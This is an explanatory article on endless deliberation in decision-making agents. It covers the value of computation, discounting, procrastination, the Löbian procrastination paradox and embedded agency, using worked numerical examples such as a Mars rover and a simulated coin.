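# Endless deliberation in agents that can think or act, and how to interrupt it

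## An agent that can think or act

Endless deliberation is a failure in which an agent that could act keeps thinking and never acts. In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Most agents can also delay a choice while they work out what their actions would lead to, which usually leads to better choices. But there is nearly always more to work out, so an agent that waits until it has worked everything out may never act.

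*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) describes a Mars rover that has to decide what to do as a sandstorm approaches. The terrain is too large and uncertain to compute a full policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation the rover might meet) in advance. So the rover plans its route as it goes, and the longer it plans, the better the route tends to be. But planning drains power, and if the rover plans for too long without getting out of the way, the storm may wreck it. The paper's other example is a space probe on its final approach to a comet. Planning for longer makes the landing safer, until the comet flies out of range.

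Endless deliberation is commonly called analysis paralysis. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom the "frame problem" of artificial intelligence (roughly, how a reasoner can tell which facts it may ignore) came down to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Computer scientists study this question as metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computation to do next and when to stop computing and act. Researchers experimenting on language models use "overthinking" for a related tendency to rely on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment.

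### The loop

The rover's situation reduces to a few lines:

```
model ← what the agent believes at the start
plan  ← a default action
repeat:
    choose "think" or "act"
    if "think":
        improve model or plan by internal computation
    if "act":
        carry out the next action of the plan
        observe the result and update the model
```

Nothing in these lines obliges the agent ever to choose "act".

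Lin sets up the choice in much the same way. The agent starts with a default policy, which may be no better than random. At every step it either takes the action its current policy recommends or takes a "no-operation" action, which gives it time for another round of planning. Lin distinguishes two things that can change from step to step, the state of the world (where the rover is and how far away the storm is) and the state of the agent's planning (how far the planning program has got).

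Thinking always changes an agent's state of mind, and sometimes the world changes meanwhile. A drone falls while it thinks, unless it uses energy to stay up. By contrast, *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) models thoughts that earn no reward and leave the world unchanged, so thinking can only help by improving a later action. Hanna and Corrado accept that this model suits board games and writing text, but suits driving in traffic poorly.

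The model in the loop is a world model, the agent's internal representation of how the world behaves, which it uses to predict what its actions would do. *Acting with Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines a model as a representation of the state of the world at a particular time, its dynamics, or both. For the rover, the state includes its position, its battery charge and its distance from the storm. The dynamics include how fast it drives over soft sand and how storms move. Almost all world models in practice are incomplete and partly wrong, but they can still be useful.

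An agent has good reason to want a better model of its environment. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel prove that any agent able to generalise to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also show that higher performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model.

To compare actions, the agent needs a utility for each outcome as well as a model. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an example from Poh and Horvitz (2013), *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, a host must choose between an outdoor and an indoor party. The outdoor party has a utility of 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and the indoor party has a utility of 0.57 in sunshine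 and 0.67 in rain. If the chance of rain is 0.4, the outdoor party has an expected utility of 0.60 and the indoor party has 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.61, so the host chooses the indoor party by a margin of 0.01.

The textbook rule of taking the action with the highest expected utility ignores the time needed to calculate it. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff (2013) object that classical decision theory assumes an ideal agent that can weigh every alternative before choosing, whereas a real agent may be unable even to list the alternatives, and the world keeps changing while it deliberates. Such an agent must also balance the benefits of more computation against the disadvantages of acting on a partial result, as Horvitz (2013) argues in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*.

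Discounting is a common way to penalize delay. The agent uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. Hanna and Corrado use γ = 0.9 in their worked example and discount a step of thought the same as a step of action. An immediate reward of 1 therefore falls to 0.9 if the agent thinks for one step first, and to about 0.35 if it thinks for ten. They conclude that an optimal policy never thinks, because it would do better to act immediately than to take the same action after k thoughts. Thinking helps only an agent whose current policy is worse than one it could reach by thinking, which is true of every agent that anyone is likely to build.

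### Three ways of improving a model

"Improving the model" can mean computing more with the model the agent already has, expanding that model, or gathering data from the world.

A rover computes more when it runs another thousand simulated drives across its existing map, as does a chess program when it searches two moves deeper. The extra computation leaves the map and the rules of chess unchanged and only works out more of what follows from them.

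Model expansion adds something new to the model, such as a hypothesis, a variable or a finer distinction. Poh and Horvitz's host might notice that "rain" lumps together drizzle and downpour. Suppose the two are equally likely, and an outdoor party in drizzle is worth slightly more than nothing (utility 0.10). Once the host adjusts the indoor utilities to match, outdoors comes to 0.62 and indoors to 0.61, which reverses the decision. Then he remembers the porch, which falls in between at 0.614. Then it occurs to him that the weather depends on the wind. Each addition takes time to assess and can also make the enlarged problem slower to solve. Poh and Horvitz account for these two effects separately.

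Gathering data means updating the model with observations of the world. For example, the rover photographs the dune ahead, or puts one wheel on the sand and measures how far it sinks.

Gathering data is the only one of the three that needs contact with the world. The rover could compute and expand with its cameras off and its wheels locked until its battery ran out. Taking a photograph counts as "act" in the loop above because its result comes from outside the rover. A rover that kept photographing dunes until the storm hit would also fail, but not through endless deliberation.

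What looks like a single activity can involve deliberating, gathering data, or both. Poh and Horvitz mention an expensive telephone service that gives very accurate forecasts. The host can add a "forecast" variable to his model just by thinking, but he has to call the service to learn the forecast. Or suppose he believes that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. Settling the exact figure would be worth about 0.02 to him on average, because he would hold the party outdoors if the chance were a little under 0.4. He is deliberating if he settles it by reflecting on what he already knows about the local weather, and gathering data if he goes out and looks at the sky.

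Simulated trials are the easiest kind of thinking to mistake for acting, because they arrive one at a time and look like observations. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) stress in *Selecting Computations* that a real trial has the real consequences of the action, whereas a simulated trial only takes computing time, usually the same amount whether the simulated action turns out well or badly. The rover can drive off a cliff a thousand times in simulation, which uses electricity but doesn't damage it.

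### What counts as endless deliberation

Let V(t) be what the agent itself expects to gain if it thinks for t steps and then acts, with the cost of those t steps taken off. Let V(∞) be what it gets if it thinks for ever. The agent deliberates endlessly if

1. at every step it prefers thinking to acting, so that it never acts; and
2. V(t) is greater than V(∞) for at least one t.

The second condition is that acting at some step would have been better by the agent's own standard, meaning its utilities, world model and valuation of time. An onlooker's opinion that the rover should have moved by now does not settle this. If the agent discounts future utility and thinking yields no utility, V(∞) is zero, and the condition holds as soon as the agent has any action from which it expects a gain. If every thought reduces utility by a fixed positive amount, V(∞) is minus infinity, and any action with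 a finite expected utility would have been better.

Condition 2 also excludes a case that resembles the failure but isn't one. Hanna and Corrado leave negative rewards out of their analysis because an agent facing only losses would keep thinking to postpone them, and so would never act. But if thinking carries no penalty, the agent has made no mistake by its own standard, since it avoids the losses entirely.

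Slow deliberation is different from endless deliberation, even when nobody can say in advance how long it will last. Hay and colleagues give an example with two options. One succeeds half the time. The other has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, with equal probability. The agent can run simulated trials of the second option, but each trial reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. Only the surplus of successes over failures in these trials matters to the decision. When the reduction per trial is small enough, the best policy is to continue while the surplus is -1, 0 or 1 and stop once it reaches -2 or 2. Successes and failures can alternate for any number of trials, so no fixed number is sure to be enough. But the probability of such a run shrinks exponentially with its length, and Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy stops with probability one.

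It is hard to tell from outside whether an agent will think forever or eventually act. Someone who has watched it think for a year still can't rule out that it will stop a minute later. The difference lies in the rule the agent uses to choose between thinking and acting, so an observer has to examine that rule.

An agent in endless deliberation finishes each round of thought, then chooses to think again. A program that hangs, by contrast, enters the "think" branch and never returns to that choice, perhaps because a search routine is stuck in a loop. Each round of deliberation may improve the agent's model, and the agent can have a usable plan in memory throughout. Lin's model assumes that the agent always has an action available, because it can pause its planner after any number of instructions and read off an action for its current situation. (A planner that can return a usable answer whenever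 it is stopped, and tends to return better ones the longer it runs, is an anytime algorithm.)

### A coin to predict

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of the choice between thinking and acting that is small enough to work out by hand. An agent must make one yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a share price will rise. It gains 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. It can deliberate first, and each step gives it one piece of evidence for one answer or the other but subtracts a fixed amount from its reward.

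In a coin version of the problem, the agent must predict a single toss of a coin whose bias it does not know. It has a simulator that lands heads with the same probability as the real coin, but it can estimate that probability only by running simulated tosses and counting the results, with a penalty of c for each toss. This is further computation with the agent's present model, and it helps only because the example assumes the simulator is accurate. Callaway and colleagues cap the deliberation at 29 simulated tosses. Without the cap, it would end only when the agent chose to stop.

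Before the first toss, the agent considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Hay and colleagues also use this uniform prior. Let a be the number of simulated heads plus one, and b the number of simulated tails plus one. The agent's probability that the real coin lands heads is a/(a+b). The extra one in each count keeps the agent from becoming certain too early. After a single simulated head, it puts the chance of heads at 2/3, whereas the raw tally would put it at 1.

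The agent predicts whichever side has the higher count, and is right with probability p = max(a, b)/(a+b). Its expected utility from predicting now is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, which simplifies to

|a − b| / (a + b).

For the first two tosses, before taking off their cost, this gives:

| Simulated tosses so far | Counts (a, b) | Probability of getting there | Worth of predicting now |
|---|---|---|---|
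| 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) or (1, 2) | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2, both the same | (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2, one of each | (2, 2) | 1/3 | 0 |

With no tosses the agent can only guess, and a guess is worth 0 on average. One toss raises the expected value of predicting to 1/3, whichever way it lands. A second toss matches the first with probability 2/3, which raises the value to 1/2. Otherwise it cancels the first, and the value returns to 0. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, the same as after one toss. The second toss adds nothing on its own because it can confirm the prediction or leave the agent guessing, but can't reverse the prediction. It is worth making only if a third may follow.

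Even an agent that knew the bias exactly would expect to gain only 1/2, averaged over all the biases the coin might have. At c = 0.01, fifty simulated tosses would cancel that gain, so an agent that committed at the outset to running fifty would expect to do no better than one that guessed blind. An agent that never stops tossing does worse than either, because it loses 0.01 a round without limit and gains nothing. Had it made a prediction after the first toss, it would have gained about 0.32 on average.

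## Why such an agent may never act

The agent in the coin example loses 0.01 for each simulated toss, which gives it a reason to stop. Without this penalty, it may prefer another toss to a prediction at every step. An agent can get stuck similarly if there is no penalty for delay, if it trusts its later self to act, or if it holds itself to a standard it can never meet. Each of these causes depends on a particular assumption, and changing that assumption removes it.

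### Free thought

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies earlier versions of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Good compares two options. The agent can choose an act now, or it can first learn the result of an experiment and then choose. Let P(e) be the probability that the agent gives to result e, and let EU(A | e) be the expected utility of act A given that result. The two options are worth

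```
choose now:    max over acts A of  [ Σ P(e) × EU(A | e) ]
learn first:   Σ P(e) × [ max over acts A of  EU(A | e) ]
```

where Σ adds up over all the possible results. An agent that chooses now takes the same act whatever the result would have been. An agent that learns first can take the best act for each result, and given that result, the best act is at least as good as the one it would have taken anyway. So learning first can't be worth less. It is worth more if at least one possible result would make the agent prefer a different act.

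The gain can be large. The host in the party example expects 0.61 if he chooses now. With a free and perfectly accurate forecast, he can go outdoors in sunshine and indoors in rain, which raises his expectation to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.87.

An editor's preamble to Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990) offers the theorem as a reason to continue collecting new evidence. It applies to the coin because a simulated toss works like an experiment. The agent has a probability for each result and updates on whichever one it gets. The agent's uniform prior makes every number of heads from 0 to n equally likely. If n is odd, one side leads the other by 1, 3, 5 and so on up to n, all with the same probability, so the average lead is (n + 1)/2. The worth of predicting is the lead divided by n + 2, which on average comes to

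(n + 1) / (2(n + 2)).

| Simulated tosses | Expected worth of predicting afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.429 |
| 9 | 0.455 |
| 29 | 0.484 |
| 99 | 0.495 |

An even number of tosses is worth the same as the odd number just before it. After any odd number n of tosses, two more add 1/((n + 2)(n + 4)), which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The total worth approaches 0.5, the value of knowing the bias exactly, but no finite number of tosses reaches it.

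Even a lopsided run of results doesn't make the agent stop. Suppose the first ten tosses all land heads. Predicting heads is now worth 10/12, or about 0.833, and knowing the exact bias would add only about 0.00008, because the coin is very unlikely to favour tails. Since tossing carries no penalty, even this small potential gain leads the agent to keep tossing, so it never predicts and receives 0.

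Good's theorem shows that any finite amount of free information is worth having before a choice. It doesn't justify gathering information forever, because his second option is to learn *and then choose*, and an agent that accepts every further offer of information never chooses.

The proof also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and can look without changing anything that affects the success of its acts. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" and examines these assumptions to find out why. For example, a buyer who inspects a painting in front of the seller may do worse than one who bids without looking, if the seller notices his interest and raises the price. Simulated tosses avoid this problem because nothing outside the agent reacts to them.

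A less obvious assumption is that the agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this as central to classical Bayesian rationality. Such an agent would have no use for computation. The coin example avoids this problem by treating a simulator's output as an observation. Model expansion is harder to handle. The host who remembers his porch had never assigned a probability to remembering it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that adding the porch to his model will help. He may still keep looking for such additions if he loses nothing by looking.

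Any fixed penalty per toss removes this cause of endless deliberation, because the gain from another toss shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below the penalty. A cap on the number of tosses also removes it.

### Free delay

An agent may also keep waiting because the reward for acting grows over time. Suppose it can act once, at any step n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and receives a reward of 1 − 1/n when it does. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Because the reward keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it, no step is best. The agent would always get more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

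The philosopher John Pollock illustrated the same difficulty with wine in a 1983 article, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" improves forever, and Pollock asks when we should drink it. Whatever date the owner picks, a later one would be better. The owner can't choose the option with the highest expected utility, because there isn't one.

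With a discount factor, there is again a best step at which to act. At γ = 0.95, the payoff from acting at step n is worth 0.95^n × (1 − 1/n) to the agent at the start.

| Step | Payoff | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.451 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.572 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.611 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.619 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.539 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.006 |

The best step is the fifth. In general, the agent gains by waiting from step n to step n + 1 only if 1 − γ is less than 1/n², so it waits until n reaches about 1/√(1 − γ). More patient agents wait longer. At γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best, and at γ = 0.999, the best step is the 32nd. But for every γ below 1, the agent eventually acts.

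Discounting works here because the payoff levels off. If the payoff instead grew by 1 at each step without limit, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 would still act, at step 19 or 20, but it would not act if the payoff doubled at each step. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles in value at each step and needs a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent that believes it has an infinite future keeps maintaining the reservoir forever and never taps it. A discount factor of 0.95 does not change this, because the discounted value still grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step.

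The same paper has a version with the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until the first tail and the prize doubles with every head. The expected prize is infinite, so a naive player values another game more than any prize already won. The player will always give up the winnings and pay a fee to play again, if offered the chance. Discounting fails here as well, because 0.95 times infinity is still infinity. An upper bound on utility removes the problem when combined with a discount factor or some other penalty for delay.

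The difficulty also arises in theory for universal agents, which are meant to do well in any environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward over a lifetime of m steps. Hutter keeps m finite at first, mainly because the limit of an infinite lifetime may not exist. In the delay example, an agent with a lifetime of 100 steps acts at step 100 and gets 0.99, and one with a lifetime of 1,000 steps acts at step 1,000 and gets 0.999. As the lifetime grows, the agent's reward approaches 1, but its policy approaches waiting forever, which earns 0. Hutter remarks that immortal agents are lazy, and gives an example with work and holidays in which such an agent earns a total reward of 0.

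*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* argues that giving the agent a known lifetime is awkward, because how long people are willing to run a system often depends on how good its outputs are. The paper considers exponential damping, another name for discounting, as a way to keep the agent from delaying a good output for a marginal gain, but objects that damping introduces an arbitrary time-scale. In the delay example, the agent acts at step 5 if the designer sets γ to 0.95 and at step 32 if the designer sets it to 0.999, and the problem gives no reason to prefer either value.

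The paper also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and observes that people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years. A simple version of this fails in the delay example, although it looks less arbitrary. At step 10 the agent looks ahead to step 20 and plans to act then, which would yield 0.95. At step 20 it looks ahead to step 40, where acting yields 0.975, so it puts off acting again, and it will do the same at step 40.

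A fixed deadline ends the waiting, but often at the last moment. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study agents that must take an unpleasant "labour" action a certain number of times within a fixed number of steps to complete a task. They find that an agent working alone tends to delay its labour, a pattern they call "critical completion". If it needed three labour actions in ten steps, it could idle until step 8.

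The owner of the wine could also settle for a good enough date instead of the best one. If he is content with 0.9, he drinks the wine at step 10, though the choice of 0.9 is as arbitrary as the choice of a discount factor.

### Trust in a later self

Some agents put off acting even though they dislike delay, because at each step they expect to act soon. In Schwarz's *Rational procrastination*, Professor Procrastinate has an overdue phone call to make but would rather play a computer game. He values present pleasure more than future pleasure, so he decides to play now and call later. When later comes, he reasons the same way and postpones the call again.

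A penalty for delay may not be enough to make him call. Suppose he values an hour of play at 3 when it is happening but at 1 when he looks ahead to it, and each hour's delay to the call carries a penalty of 1. If he calls now, he loses 3 in play. If he calls in an hour, he expects to lose 2, 1 in play and 1 for the delay. He therefore plans to call in an hour, but an hour later he faces the same choice and puts the call off again. With a constant discount factor of γ = 0.95, he would call now, because he would value the next hour's play at 2.85 and the delay would raise the total loss from waiting to 3.85.

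*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a similar "paralysis" in robots. A robot at the start of a small grid has two nearly equal routes to its goal, and its planner charges a small cost for committing to either. Each time the robot replans, waiting one more cycle looks slightly better than moving. This happens only if the planner doesn't account for the robot facing the same cost in the next cycle. The paper lists as one possible cause a controller that replans every cycle without a minimum-step rule or a hysteresis rule, which keeps the current choice unless another is better by a clear margin. Adding either rule would get the robot moving.

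The professor and the robot both misjudge what they will do next. In the procrastination paradox, the agent appears to have a proof that it can safely wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the paradox in a 2013 technical report, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version with a button. The agent wants someone to press the button and doesn't care when. It can press now or do nothing, and if it does nothing it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. It acts on its default, which is to press, unless it can prove that doing nothing is at least as good. It reasons as follows:

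1. If I do nothing, my successor at the next step will either press the button or prove that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing.
2. Whatever my successor proves is true.
3. Either way, doing nothing now is at least as good as pressing now.

So the agent does nothing. Every successor goes through the same three steps and also does nothing, so nobody ever presses the button. The same can happen if "doing nothing" means thinking for one more step. The agent then leaves the decision to a later self that knows at least as much, so deferring looks safe.

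The fault is in step 2. The successor uses the same rules of proof as the agent, so an agent that trusts everything its successor proves is also trusting everything it can prove itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent theory strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, because such a theory can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem goes further, showing that if such a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A theory that proved this implication for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including both that the button gets pressed and that it doesn't.

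A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* says the argument fails because it is an induction with no base case. Each agent would be right to wait if some later agent pressed the button, but nothing in the argument makes any of them press it.

Fallenstein and Soares then consider an agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. ZFC can't prove its own soundness, so the agent can't complete step 2. It finds no proof that waiting is safe, so it takes its default action and presses the button. But it also can't justify handing over to *any* successor that reasons as it does, even one that is obviously safe. They call this the Löbian obstacle. A good repair has to let the agent trust its successors in harmless cases without bringing the paradox back.

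One repair gives each successor a weaker theory. T₀ is ZFC, and each theory Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the assumption that what Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify another by the same argument. This solves the button problem, since the agent can put off pressing at most seven times. But Fallenstein and Soares find the repair unsatisfactory, because a self-improving agent would want to rewrite itself more than seven times.

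Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs an infinite sequence of theories. Each theory Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then the next theory is consistent. For any particular n, arithmetic can prove the condition by a mechanical check, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. Arithmetic can't prove the condition for every n at once, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent, and this is how the sequence avoids conflict with Löb's theorem.

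However, Fallenstein's chain works only for goals that, if they fail, fail at some definite time. "Do not destroy the world" is such a goal, because it requires the world to survive up to every time t, and a finite check can settle each t, assuming the world is computable. "Press the button eventually" is not, because there is never a moment at which it has definitely failed. An agent in the chain can pass on the first kind of goal forever, but it can't use the chain to justify leaving the button to its successors.

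An earlier chain by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had no such restriction, since each theory implied that whatever the next one proved was true. Fallenstein points out that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning they prove some false statements. In such a chain, the agents can all prove that one of them will press the button even though none of them does. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) reports that a program can list an endless chain of theories that each prove the next "1-consistent", but no program can do the same for the stronger property of 2-consistency.

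Fallenstein and Soares also extend the chain to agents that discount. With discounting, the total reward available after step t has a limit that shrinks as t grows. A finite check therefore gives a close estimate of the whole future, which lets Fallenstein's method handle the goal. In the button example, discounting makes the agent press even without the chain. If a press at the next step is worth only 0.95 of a press now, the agent can't prove that waiting is as good, so it presses. But this agent has to care when the button is pressed, which the original agent did not. One participant in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* doubts that we should always want discounting, because it implies that there is some time t at which it would be almost as good for a wonderful civilization to last until t and then die as to last indefinitely.

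Other proposals limit what the agent may leave to its successor or assume about it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it serves only as an assistant that proves theorems. The first agent then can't leave the button to its successor, but it can't delegate any other action either. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* resolves what it calls the procrastinator paradox by having the agent assume that whatever it doesn't do now, such as washing the dishes, it will never do, which makes doing it now critical. In the paper's example, a sender that has to get one bit across a line that may lose messages transmits in every round. The assumption gets the agent to act, but it is often false, so the agent will do things now that it could safely have left until later.

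Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't avoid the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, designed to get around the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows something similar for reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and which randomize where a definite answer would be contradictory. Each agent in a sequence asks the oracle how likely it is that a later agent will press the button, and must press it if the answer is less than 1. Suppose the probability that agent 5 or a later agent presses were less than 1. Then the probability that agent 6 or a later agent presses would also be less than 1, so agent 5 would have to press, which contradicts the supposition. The oracle must therefore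 answer 1 to every agent. An agent that receives this answer doesn't have to press, so the oracle can consistently answer 1 every time even if no agent ever presses.

It is unclear how much this matters for real agents. The paradox requires an endless line of successors, and one commenter in the same discussion doubts that such infinite buck-passing could happen in real life. If there is a last agent and it knows it is last, it has to press the button. If nobody knows which agent will be last, each step of waiting carries some risk that nobody will press, and an agent that accounts for this risk presses now. A small doubt about the successor has the same effect, because pressing now is certain to work and is therefore better than leaving the button to a line of successors that has even a 1% chance of never pressing it. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal proof is an unrealistic way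 to reason about the physical world, but they expect a self-improving agent to use something like it when it needs very high confidence in the program of a future version of itself.

### A standard the agent cannot meet

An agent may also intend to act as soon as it is ready, but define "ready" so that it never is. For example, hardly any agent can ever carry out the prudent-sounding instruction "Act once the model is complete."

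*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why such an agent may never act. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game and can hold all of it in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, so he could finish his model before acting. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change. Because she is smaller than it, she can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. If she waited to finish one before acting, she would never act.

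An agent "can't fit inside its own head," as MIRI puts it, because its memory has fewer possible states than the world that contains it. A memory of N bits can be in 2^N states, but a world made up of that memory and one more bit can be in 2^(N+1), so the memory can't hold a separate record for each. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory is also part of the world.

A small agent might still hold a complete model in another sense. MIRI's essay allows that an agent could know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, which might take little room to store, but work out their consequences only very approximately. If the agent waits to act until it has worked out all the consequences, it will never act, because any set of beliefs rich enough to include arithmetic has more consequences than an agent can ever derive.

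Sometimes the model changes the thing it describes. The essay gives the example of someone who wants an accurate map of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. A mapmaker who waits to publish until the map is right will never publish, however much paper there is.

Waiting for one's beliefs to settle can also fail. Suppose a simulated coin is fair, but the agent has only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the odds drift one way and then the other, and return to even again and again without end. The true hypothesis is missing from the agent's list, so no amount of tossing settles the question. (An agent with a misspecified model like this one can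 also act too soon, on a confident mistake.)

Engineers can accidentally give a robot a standard it cannot meet. In *The Irrational Machine*, one possible cause of paralysis is a collision margin so cautious that it rules out both of the first steps open to the robot. However often the robot replans, it will find no permitted step unless engineers reduce the margin.

The general remedy is to replace the standard with one that the agent can meet and can tell it has met. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, proposes something like this for agents such as a rover exploring a largely unknown planet. He argues that searching for the best plan is hopeless in the real world, and that a best plan may not even exist. The agent should instead find a good overall plan and improve it as better ones come along. A rover that follows this advice always has a plan it could carry out, while a rover holding out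 for the best plan may not. But the advice includes no rule for when the rover should stop improving its plan and set off. The owner of the ever-better wine could follow the advice exactly and still never open the bottle, by always replacing the planned date for drinking it with a later one.

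## Stopping when more thought is not worth its cost

Pollock's rover always has a plan, but it must also decide when to stop improving the plan and set off. The usual rule in metareasoning lets the agent keep thinking only while the likely gain from more thought outweighs the disadvantages.

### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's action, minus the computation's cost. The agent thinks while some computation has a positive value and acts when none does. Hay and colleagues trace the idea to a 1968 paper by Matheson, who borrowed from Howard's theory of the value of information. I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Protos, an early system described in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, used information about its own progress on a problem to find the ideal time to stop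 computing and act.

Callaway and colleagues follow Russell and Wefald (1991) in defining the value of a computation as the improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of everything the agent computes along the way. A toss of the simulated coin can therefore be worth making because of the tosses that may follow it. Schut and Wooldridge's review of such methods, *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, describes Russell and Wefald's agent as one that chooses at every moment between deliberating and acting by comparing their expected values.

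The coin example is simple enough that we can work out the full stopping rule. If each toss reduces the agent's gain by 0.01, the agent does best to toss until one side leads by three. From the twelfth toss on, a lead of two is enough, and at the 29th toss any lead is enough. Half the time the first three tosses agree, and the agent predicts immediately. On average it makes about 5.5 tosses, and its expected net gain is 0.405. If it had to fix the number of tosses in advance, the best choice would be five, with an expected net gain of 0.379.

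### Why the rule rules out endless thought

Let R be the most that thinking could add to the expected utility of the agent's action, let c be the cost of each step of thought, and let E[N] be the average number of steps that the best policy takes. The best policy can't do worse than acting at once, because acting at once is one of the policies open to it. So

```
worth of acting now  ≤  worth of the eventual action − c × E[N]
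                     ≤  worth of acting now + R − c × E[N]
```

and it follows that E[N] ≤ R/c. In the coin example, R is 1/2, the value of knowing the exact bias. At c = 0.01, the agent makes at most 50 tosses on average. (Hay and colleagues, who prove the general result, set R to the value of knowing each option's outcome. For the coin, that would mean knowing how the real toss will land, which is worth 1 and gives a looser bound of 100. Simulated tosses can't reveal more than the bias, so 1/2 will do.)

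A policy that takes infinitely many steps on average has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the best policy stops with probability one. The bound on the average number of steps also limits how often long deliberations can happen. If the average is at most 50, no more than one deliberation in ten can reach 500 steps.

The argument works only if R is finite, which it is not for the St Petersburg player. The cost of each step must also not shrink toward zero. If each toss cost half as much as the one before, infinitely many tosses would cost only twice as much as the first. Hay and colleagues describe their fixed cost as a simplification.

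A less obvious condition is that the agent's expectations about its own thinking must be consistent. An agent that estimates the value of each thought afresh can follow the rule and never act. Suppose the party host always believes that the next detail he thinks of will improve his decision by 0.02 on average, and that thinking of it will lower his utility by 0.01. Under the rule, he should carry on, however many of the previous details turned out to be useless. But the utilities in his problem all lie between 0 and 1, so a hundred details can't each add 0.02. If he had estimated the value of the whole series, he would have had to expect less from the later details.

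### Whether there is a fixed limit

The agent takes at most R/c steps on average, but in general there is no upper limit on how many it might take, as the two-option example from Hay and colleagues showed. Whether the uncertain option succeeds one third or two thirds of the time, two trials produce one success and one failure with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the agent is then back where it started. The probability that this happens ten times in a row, over 20 trials, is (4/9)^10, or about 3 in 10,000.

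This example also shows that an agent can be right to spend more on a decision than the decision was worth. Suppose each trial costs 0.005. At the start, knowing the true rate would be worth 1/12, or about 0.083. After 18 trials with equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent has spent 0.09, which is more than that. It should still run another trial, because it faces the same choice as at the start and can't recover what it has spent. Such long runs are rare, and the agent runs 3.6 trials on average.

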